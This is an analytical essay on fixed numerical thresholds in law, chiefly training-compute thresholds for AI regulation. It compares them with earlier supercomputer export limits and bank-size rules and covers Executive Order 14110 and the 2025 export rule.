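# Fixed Legal Thresholds for AI and the Power to Change Them

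## Rules, standards and who may move the line

Several governments now regulate AI models in tiers. Developers of ordinary models have few or no special duties, while developers of very capable ones must report on them, assess their risks or publish a safety plan. Legislators have to draw a boundary between the two, and many have set it at a fixed amount of training computation. Developers keep changing how they train models after this threshold is set, so legislators also have to decide who may change the threshold, and how. Lawyers and economists worked on both problems long before AI, using speed limits, pollution and contract law as examples.

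Suppose a law's upper tier begins at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that computers perform during training. One company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains one with 1.01 × 10^26. The two models may be equally able to do what worried the legislators, such as help someone make a biological weapon, yet only the second company has any duties. Any numerical line has this effect, and at first it may matter little. But three years later, better methods might let a company reach the same abilities with a fifth of the computation, while some models well above the line look harmless by comparison. The number would still be clear, but it would no longer track danger, which was its purpose. Should officials keep applying it until the legislature votes again? Should an agency be able to correct it? Or should the statute have named the danger instead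 of a number?

### Rules and standards

A numerical limit is what legal theorists call a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone acts. "Poses systemic risk" is a standard, because an official decides what it means when applying it to each case. Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* illustrates the difference with a speed limit. Under a limit of 55 miles per hour, a driver doing 60 has broken the law in any weather, and the court needs to know only the speed. If the law instead requires people to "drive reasonably", the court has to establish what the road conditions were, and drivers have to guess beforehand how a court would assess them. Montana once replaced its numerical limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, according to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*.

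Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, uses the age of majority to illustrate the drawbacks of rules. Suppose legislators want to deny legal capacity to people too immature to choose freely. If they set the line at 21, the rule is over-inclusive because it denies capacity to some mature nineteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it grants capacity to some immature adults. Kennedy says outright that such a rule requires officials to act arbitrarily. Legislators accept this when they expect worse from officials who apply a direct test of maturity. Those officials could act from corruption or political bias without anyone noticing, and citizens could not plan around their decisions.

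Under a rule, a person who cares only about avoiding punishment can also "walk the line", in Kennedy's phrase, by obeying the letter of the rule while doing what the legislators wanted to stop. A vague standard leaves that person unsure which conduct is safe. Defenders of rules reply that vagueness also deters useful conduct, and that an unpredictable penalty may deter less than a mild one that is nearly certain. The same exchange recurs across many fields of law, and *Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) examines that pattern. Fon and Parisi cite Sullivan (1992) for the usual argument that rules give private parties certainty and consistency and spare courts the work of weighing every circumstance afresh.

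In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) looked for ways to avoid choosing between rules and standards. One is to prefer rules that say who is entitled to what and leave the outcome to private bargaining. Another, more relevant to AI thresholds, is "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may make a rule less rigid. An agency that can raise or lower a compute threshold has a formal version of that permission.

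### Counting the costs

Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of total cost. According to Fon and Parisi, Ehrlich and Posner expected legislators to favor rules where the regulated conduct varies little from case to case, and saw that detailed rules go out of date faster when circumstances change. Training runs only partly fit the first condition. Their arithmetic varies little, but the capabilities of the finished models vary a good deal.

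Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards purely by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. Legislators can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or they can ban "hazardous substances" and let a court decide, after a release, whether the chemical was hazardous. Either way, someone has to find out which chemicals are dangerous. The government does that research once if it writes a list, whereas under the general ban each company has to do it before a discharge and the court has to do it again afterwards.

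A simple formula captures most of this:

Total cost = M + (N × a) + E

M is the cost of making the law, N the number of times anyone applies it, a the cost of each application to companies and officials together, and E the cost of errors, meaning harmless conduct that the law burdens and harmful conduct that it misses. A rule usually has the higher M and the lower a. With R for the rule and S for the standard, the rule is cheaper overall when

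M(R) − M(S) < N × [a(S) − a(R)] + [E(S) − E(R)]

so the more often people apply a law, the stronger the case for a rule. At first sight that weakens the case for a compute number, since few companies train very large models. But N also includes every company that has to find out that the law does *not* apply to it, and a number lets most of them do that at a glance. The formula flattens Kaplow's argument in one respect: people are more likely to know a rule than a standard that gets its content only after they act, and the resulting better behavior appears here only as a lower E.

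Fon and Parisi add ageing. They treat precision as a dial, s, and look for the setting that maximizes

N × V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N × C(s, σ, κ)

where V is the value of the law each time someone applies it, F the cost of enacting it and C the cost of deciding a case. The Greek letters stand for conditions that legislators face: ω for how quickly the law becomes obsolete, λ for how hard it is to pass legislation, κ for the complexity of the subject and σ for how specialized the courts are. At the best setting, a little more precision brings just enough extra benefit across all N applications to pay for the extra cost of enactment. More frequent application pushes that setting toward precise rules, and faster obsolescence pushes it toward general standards. If both increase together, the model gives no general answer. A field in which companies release more models each year and also keep changing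 how they train them falls into exactly that gap.

In this model obsolescence makes a law less valuable. One can also count the cost of remaking it directly. Suppose that officials remake a rule every T years at a cost of M each time, that n applications arise each year, and that the yearly cost of the rule's errors starts at zero and grows by g for each year of its age. The average cost per year is

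M/T + (n × a) + (g × T)/2

Remaking the rule more often raises the first term, the cost of remaking, and lowers the last, the cost of errors. Their sum is smallest when the rule is remade at intervals of T = √(2M/g), where it equals √(2Mg). This minimum depends equally on the speed of ageing (g) and the cost of each amendment (M), so if ageing doubles in speed, halving the cost of each amendment leaves the minimum unchanged.

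The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year. Officials and companies make 20 classifications a year. Each costs 0.01 under a numerical threshold and 0.25 under an open standard, because applying the standard requires testing, lawyers and argument. The standard costs 2 to enact, lasts ten years and produces errors that cost 1 a year. Revising the threshold costs 8 if the legislature does it and 0.5 if an agency does. The value of g is 0.2 if the threshold ages slowly and 4 if it ages fast.

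| Form of the line | Making and remaking | Applying | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Number, slow ageing, legislature revises every 10 years | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Number, fast ageing, legislature revises every 10 years | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Number, fast ageing, legislature revises every 2 years | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Number, fast ageing, agency revises every year | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

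When the technology changes slowly, a numerical threshold is clearly better than a standard. When the threshold ages quickly, the standard is better than a threshold revised by the legislature, even at the legislature's lowest-cost interval of two years. If an agency makes the revisions instead, the threshold is again the better choice. On these figures, a threshold that ages quickly is still better than the standard as long as each revision costs less than 4.5 and officials revise at the best interval.

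Different inputs would change all of these totals. The table also leaves out the risk that the agency picks bad numbers. An agency that can move a line is open to the same bias and lobbying that legislators wanted a rule to prevent. The table also leaves out what happens to models that companies trained under the old number. Kaplow treats that question, how far a new rule should apply to earlier investments, as a separate problem.

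The figures in the top row can also change. A standard can become cheaper to apply as decisions accumulate and show companies what to expect. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, describe such decisions as a stock of capital that loses value when conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee. In a fast-moving field, then, the guidance built up under a standard also becomes outdated, and officials have to keep paying to replace it. Law & Liberty's essay, by contrast, argues that better computer search and prediction will make it easier to foresee how a court will apply a standard. If that is right, the figure of 0.25 per case is too high.

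### Precision and the power to amend

How precise a line is and who may change it are separate choices, though people often conflate them. A legislature can write 10^26 into a statute and let an agency reset it every year, or write "poses systemic risk" and keep any later change of wording to itself. Kaplow makes a related distinction between how detailed a law is and when it gets its detail. Rules can be more complex than standards, though many people assume the opposite. Tax codes, for example, are far more intricate than anything a jury would produce if asked to define a fair tax payment.

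Critics who call a threshold too rigid may have either of two complaints. Some may think the amount of computation is a poor indicator of danger, wherever the number is set. Others may think the number was a good test when the legislature chose it, but that the legislature is too slow to update it. Giving an agency the power to amend the threshold addresses only the second complaint.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, calls thresholds often imperfect but necessary. It advises policymakers to provide for changing a threshold's value and, if needed, replacing what it measures. The power to replace the measure is much larger, because it lets an agency redraw the whole scope of the law. An agency that may only change the value, say from 10^26 to 10^27, can do little if computation stops being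 a useful sign of danger.

Power over a threshold can also shift without any amendment to the law. Kaplow observes that if everyone knows an adjudicator will follow a certain government study, a standard works almost like a rule that contains the study's results. Similarly, an agency that announces it will presume "systemic risk" above a certain amount of compute gives companies a numerical threshold, even though the legislature never voted on one.

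Legislators have seven main devices to choose from:

- A fixed threshold is a number in the statute that only the legislature can change.
- A number that an agency can amend rests on delegated power, which lets an executive body reset it within stated limits, as the European Commission can through delegated acts unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.
- A rebuttable presumption places every model above the number in the tier, unless evidence shows that a particular model does not belong there.
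- A relative threshold sets the line at some distance from the most advanced systems of the day, so that it moves when they do.
- An open standard describes the danger in words and leaves an authority to apply them, often through designation, a decision that places one named system or company in the tier.
- A sunset clause ends the law, or a power under it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
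- A periodic review obliges someone to reassess the line at set intervals, with or without the power to change it.

These devices correct different errors. A presumption mostly corrects over-inclusion, because a developer just above the line has good reason to show that its model is harmless, while one just below has no reason to show that its model is dangerous. To catch dangerous models below the line, regulators have to designate them or lower the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that the EU's AI Act lets developers above its threshold argue that their models pose no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate models below it.

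A relative threshold never needs an amendment to keep up, but a model can drop out of the tier simply because other developers have moved ahead. A model that could help someone make a weapon this year will be just as able to do so in two years, when the threshold may no longer cover it. This is acceptable if legislators are worried about the unknown abilities of the newest systems, but a poor fit if they fear one specific ability.

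The devices also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A fixed threshold stays in force even if it is out of date. A law with a sunset clause lapses, including any parts that still work. A review without the power to amend produces a report, and the old threshold remains until the legislature acts.

### Why the number is usually training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A slow set of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast set running for a month.

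For today's language models there is a common shortcut:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below California's line of 10^26. Some models route each token through only part of the network, and for these the estimate counts only the parameters that the token uses.

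Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer chooses both quantities in the formula before training starts, so it can know in advance which side of the line it will be on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that regulators can verify the figure afterwards, and that very large training runs cost millions of dollars, which keeps universities and small companies out of the tier without an exemption. In the cost comparison, *a* is very small. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers who doubt that compute is a good measure, want clear criteria of some sort, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

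A model's training compute total is harder to dispute than a judgment about its danger, but people can still dispute what to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The same model can therefore have two totals, and near a threshold the difference could decide its tier.

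Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. As compute, data and model size increase together, a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Legislators face a similar difficulty either way, because they cannot tell from a compute total which abilities a model has acquired.

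Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that a line in FLOP will always be both over- and under-inclusive. One reason they give is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can obtain strong abilities with a fraction of the compute. They also complain that the EU and the United States chose different numbers without explaining why. And they imagine developers who stop training just short of the threshold to escape regulation, leaving their models less reliable than they could have been. They give no example of a company doing this, but it might take only a small cut in training data. Suppose the two models from the beginning each have a trillion parameters. The one below the line could have been trained on 16.5 trillion tokens and the one above it on 16.8 trillion. The second company would have avoided every duty in the upper tier by leaving out less than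 2 percent of its text.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts most of these weaknesses but still defends the threshold as a filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, provided that the law includes a way to update it. The strength of that defense depends on what developers above the threshold must do. If they only have to file a short report, legislators can set the threshold low and accept that it will cover many harmless models. If they face costly audits or a ban on release, wrongly including a model imposes a serious burden, and the exact threshold matters much more.

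## Two earlier thresholds: supercomputer exports and bank size

American officials spent years moving, defending and replacing numerical thresholds before anyone proposed one for AI. The President could raise the limit on exported supercomputers, and did so repeatedly. By contrast, a statute set the size at which a bank came under stricter supervision, and Congress did not change it for eight years, when it raised the threshold and gave the regulator some discretion.

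### Supercomputers

In the 1990s, American companies often needed a licence from the Department of Commerce to sell powerful computers to countries such as China or Russia, because buyers could use the machines to design weapons or break codes. Officials rated each computer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could send any computer to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, without a licence, and almost nothing to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Computers sent there without a licence could have a speed of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military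 ones. Officials expected 7,000-MTOPS machines to be on sale everywhere within two years, and they saw a significant number of strategic uses from 10,000 upward. The civilian limit therefore lay between the computers they thought they could no longer control and those they most wanted to keep from rivals.

They raised the third-tier limits five times by March 2002. All figures are in MTOPS:

| Rule | Licence needed above: civilian buyers | Licence needed above: military buyers | Advance notice needed above |
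|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | none at first; 2,000 from February 1998 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 | 6,500 from January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 from March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

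These allowances still excluded buyers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. The limit for other military buyers rose 95-fold in just over two years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), one of several reviews by the US Congress's audit office, reported seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise, which implies a starting limit of about 200 MTOPS. By March 2000 the civilian limit was already twice the level at which officials had identified the strategic uses four years earlier.

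### Notice to Congress, and a wait

After the 1996 change, several unlicensed computers reached China and Russia. Exporters illegally sent 17 of them to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

In November 1997 Congress added its own check in section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. A company had to notify the Commerce Department before it exported a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency, and if any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. This created little paperwork, since the rule affected only about two computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New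 U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*.

The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to send a report to four congressional committees and wait. The report had to cover the extent to which other countries already sold computers between the old and new levels, every military use for computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security. The wait was originally 180 days. In October 2000 Congress cut it to 60, not counting days after either house had adjourned for good at the end of a session. The committees had no vote on an increase, and Congress could stop one only by passing another law before the wait ended.

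The wait Congress imposed also applied only to the threshold for advance notice. The President could raise the licence limit at once, and usually did. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in August, while the notice threshold stayed at 2,000 until the following January. Until then, a company selling a 10,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese university needed no licence, but it still had to give notice and wait ten days in case of an objection.

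From July 1999 the administration was also committed to reviewing its limits every six months, about as long as the original wait, so it could announce a new limit before the last one took effect. This soon happened. The March 2000 rule, printed in the Federal Register (2000), raised the notice level to 12,500, effective August 14. On August 3, the President announced the move to 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) delayed the new notice level until February 26, 2001. It then lasted only 22 days, because the shorter wait allowed a level of 85,000 to replace it on March 20 under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

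Shortening the wait made each revision easier, which helps when a threshold quickly becomes outdated. But a revision also requires research to support the new number, and that research was the purpose of the reports to Congress.

### How officials chose the numbers

GAO repeatedly found the research behind the limits weak. The 1996 limits rested largely on a government-commissioned Stanford University study. In its 1998 review, GAO concluded that the study had no empirical evidence for calling computers at these speeds uncontrollable and never assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although that was part of its task. The study's principal author blamed a lack of government data. The executive branch raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment, and the number of export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO's inquiries suggested that third-tier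 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

The new reporting duty did not change much. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's report on the rise to 28,000 MTOPS covered 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to that speed, and did not assess what any of them meant for national security. Officials had chosen 28,000 because it was slightly above 26,000 MTOPS, the rating of the eight-processor machines that the industry expected to be widely available early in 2001. Although the threshold was formally a fixed number that the President had justified to Congress, in practice it was set relative to upcoming commercial products.

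The jump from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS started with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report predicted that ten named companies would be producing servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Several others said they had no plans to, for lack of software and customers. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. Blocked sales do not explain the hurry either, since the department had received 16 applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and had approved all but one.

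Defense officials told GAO that the limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and on what the government thought it could still control, rather than on military uses. Computers at or below that speed met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times that.

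The State Department accepted that the President's report had gaps but defended its conclusion. It argued that countries could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster, so a limit on single machines no longer kept computing power from them. GAO had supplied good evidence for this in 2000, when it called the whole control system ineffective and reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Two years later, GAO put more weight on how hard clusters are to run without a manufacturer's software, and cited a Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a single large machine. These points are compatible, because a cluster may be a poor substitute for a large machine and still be good enough for some weapons work.

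If State was right, the limit had already lost its purpose and the President's raising it only spared companies some paperwork, but if GAO was right, the increases gave up a control that still had value. The reports could not settle the matter because they dealt mainly with availability. A threshold that officials reset to match whatever is on sale will always look reasonable by that test, however much danger it lets through. The duty to report also carried no consequences, and the higher limits stayed in force after GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000 and again in 2002.

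### Changing the unit

The value of the threshold changed five times in six years, but its unit, MTOPS, was much harder to change. In December 1997 officials, manufacturers and academics met to discuss whether MTOPS was still a good measure, and found that computers' real performance could differ from their rating by a factor of two. By 2000, GAO was reporting that government experts and the industry agreed the unit was outdated. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing the unit would require changing the statute.

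It finally went in April 2006, after the United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on a substitute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. MTOPS counted short, simple operations that cheap chips had learned to do in bulk for sound and video, which overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also put collections of ordinary processors on a level with vector computers, specialized machines that process whole lists of numbers at once and that mattered more for national security. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and weights it by type of machine:

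Adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of high-precision operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the new limit was 0.75. A vector computer therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector computer at 2.5 trillion. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation.

Congress had not amended section 1211 since 2000. The administration sent the committees a report under the existing section and went ahead, although Commerce had said four years earlier that a new statute was needed. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the report again fell short of the law's requirements, and the agencies had kept no record of how they arrived at 0.75. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would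 no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical because computers went out of date in three to six years. That may well have been true, but GAO pointed out that nobody had asked Congress to drop the requirement to list them.

Some numbers in the same regulations hardly changed. One anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, and officials simply converted it into the new unit. Another provision referred to a level of 500 MTOPS, which the bureau admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Officials who have the power to update a number can still miss some of the places where it appears.

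### Banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and wrote its main size threshold into the statute. The Federal Reserve had to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital and liquidity (having enough assets that can quickly be turned into cash), and they required regular stress tests and a plan for winding up the company. If a council of regulators recommended it, the Fed could set a higher threshold for a few of the duties, such as the wind-up plans, but not for capital, liquidity or stress tests.

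A bank's assets are a rough proxy for the danger it poses, much as compute is for a model's abilities. A $60 billion bank that takes deposits and lends to local businesses is unlikely to bring down the financial system. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of bank regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better line, and Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, also came to think that $50 billion was too low. Congress did not raise the threshold until May 2018. Inflation had made little difference in the meantime, and critics mostly objected that the figure had been wrong from the start. A fixed threshold can therefore cause trouble even without fast-moving technology, because it can be set at the wrong level and stay there when correcting it means reopening a contested law.

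The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised the line to $250 billion. Companies below $100 billion left the tier immediately. Those between $100 billion and $250 billion would leave automatically after 18 months, but the Fed could keep any of the stricter standards for them if it judged them appropriate for protecting financial stability or the soundness of the banks. In 2019 the Fed put most of these companies in its lightest category for large banks, with stress tests every two years. Those with little short-term market funding no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

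Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, moving through most of this middle band in about two years. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. That weekend the government used an emergency power to protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which was about half the size. It feared runs on other banks, although both of these had well under $250 billion in assets.

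Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's review of the failure in April 2023. It blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. It criticized the Fed's lighter rules for banks of this size and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners less assertive. The review estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The Fed's first stress test of the bank was not due until 2024.

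Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Fed wrote the 2019 rules, rejected the idea that they had contributed to the failure. There is a good case that supervision mattered more than the rules. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers, and examiners can demand that a bank of any size fix its problems. An earlier stress test might not have revealed the problem, since the Fed's main scenario in those years was a recession with falling interest rates. The bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on the day it closed, far more than a 17 percent larger stock of liquid assets could have covered. Barr acknowledged in his review that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though he thought they would have made the bank more resilient.

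The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. Fed staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2022 the staff began preparing a formal agreement to make Silicon Valley Bank correct its weaknesses, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. The Fed had the authority to keep strict rules for a bank in the middle band and to force this one to fix its problems, but the same preference for lighter oversight kept it from using either power.

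## The 10^26 line of Executive Order 14110 and how a fixed number goes stale

The US government first applied a numerical threshold to AI models in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. That description is an open standard, so lawyers could argue about which models meet it. To make the standard usable, the order added a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Commerce could change.

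### An interim number

Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. These provisions did not stop companies from training or releasing a model.

The order told Commerce to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, companies had to report on:

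- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23
- any tightly networked cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Few companies had a cluster that large. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to reach 10^26.

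No general-purpose model had used 10^26 operations by October 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the line. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explained a year later that officials set the line above every existing model because they worried about abilities that models did not have yet but might soon acquire, such as real help with a biological weapon. They expected these abilities to appear first in models larger than any before. Officials therefore had to choose the number without being able to test any model above it.

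The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialized model can be dangerous within its own field. At least one model had already passed it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computation, estimated that a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times the threshold amount.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed permanent reporting rules that kept 10^26, but it had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The stopgap was therefore the order's only threshold. Because the threshold came from an executive order, Commerce could have changed it without a vote in Congress, but a new president could also abolish it in a day. Four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

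The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had already reused it in an export rule, and California wrote it into a statute, SB 53, later in 2025.

### A line tied to the best open model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce office that ran the supercomputer limits, at first under another name. It published the new rule on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of president. Companies would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and, for the first time, to send the weights of the most advanced models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and set the baseline at 10^26 operations. An exception freed companies based in the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, from most of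 the licensing.

The control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a licence for exporting them would achieve little. BIS extended this reasoning to some closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

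That made the control an early relative threshold. If a company trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a year later another company published the weights of a better one, the first model would leave the tier that day without any official action. The second company could even be Chinese, so a firm from a country the controls were meant to hold back could loosen them.

The exemption could only raise the line, though. It corrected over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, since a closed model that used 8 × 10^25 operations escaped the control even if it was the best in the world. It also added performance as a second measure, because "less powerful", in its ordinary sense, is a judgment about performance. That is harder to compare than compute, since somebody has to choose the tests.

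The rule contained one other limit that adjusted automatically, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Operators of approved data centers could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one (adapt it with further training) using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that allowed another 10^26, the same amount that made a model subject to control.

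*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the control on weights largely symbolic because of its exemptions. It also puts 10^26 at roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models of January 2025, so the control may have covered no models when it appeared.

An agency that cannot quickly repeal a threshold can still disable it by declining to enforce it, as Commerce did with the 2025 rule. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*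 (2026) found that the 2025 rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

### More models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and more models cross it. Meanwhile, algorithms improve, so developers can reach the same abilities with less compute and stay further below the threshold.

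Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so at that pace a model would have reached the threshold in about 14 months. The first one took almost two years. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones increasing each year.

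Falling prices also make a fixed threshold go stale. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a single rack of Nvidia's newest chips in 2024 had as much computing power as a building-sized supercomputer the US government unveiled two years earlier. A threshold that at first covers only a few giant companies will in time cover smaller companies and perhaps universities, which the high cost of training was supposed to exempt.

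A rising count does not prove that the line covers too many models. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is usually more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2023 would have been, because the methods are better. If officials feared one particular ability and were right about where it begins, then all 200 models above the line have that ability, and the law ought to cover them. If officials only wanted to know what the newest systems could do, they would learn nothing new from most of the 200 reports. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold could also be raised if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless.

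### The same ability for less computation

If algorithms become k times more efficient each year, then after t years a developer can match what 10^26 operations achieved at the start with

C(t) = 10^26 / k^t

The best-known estimate of k, now dated, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes k about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical faster rate for comparison.

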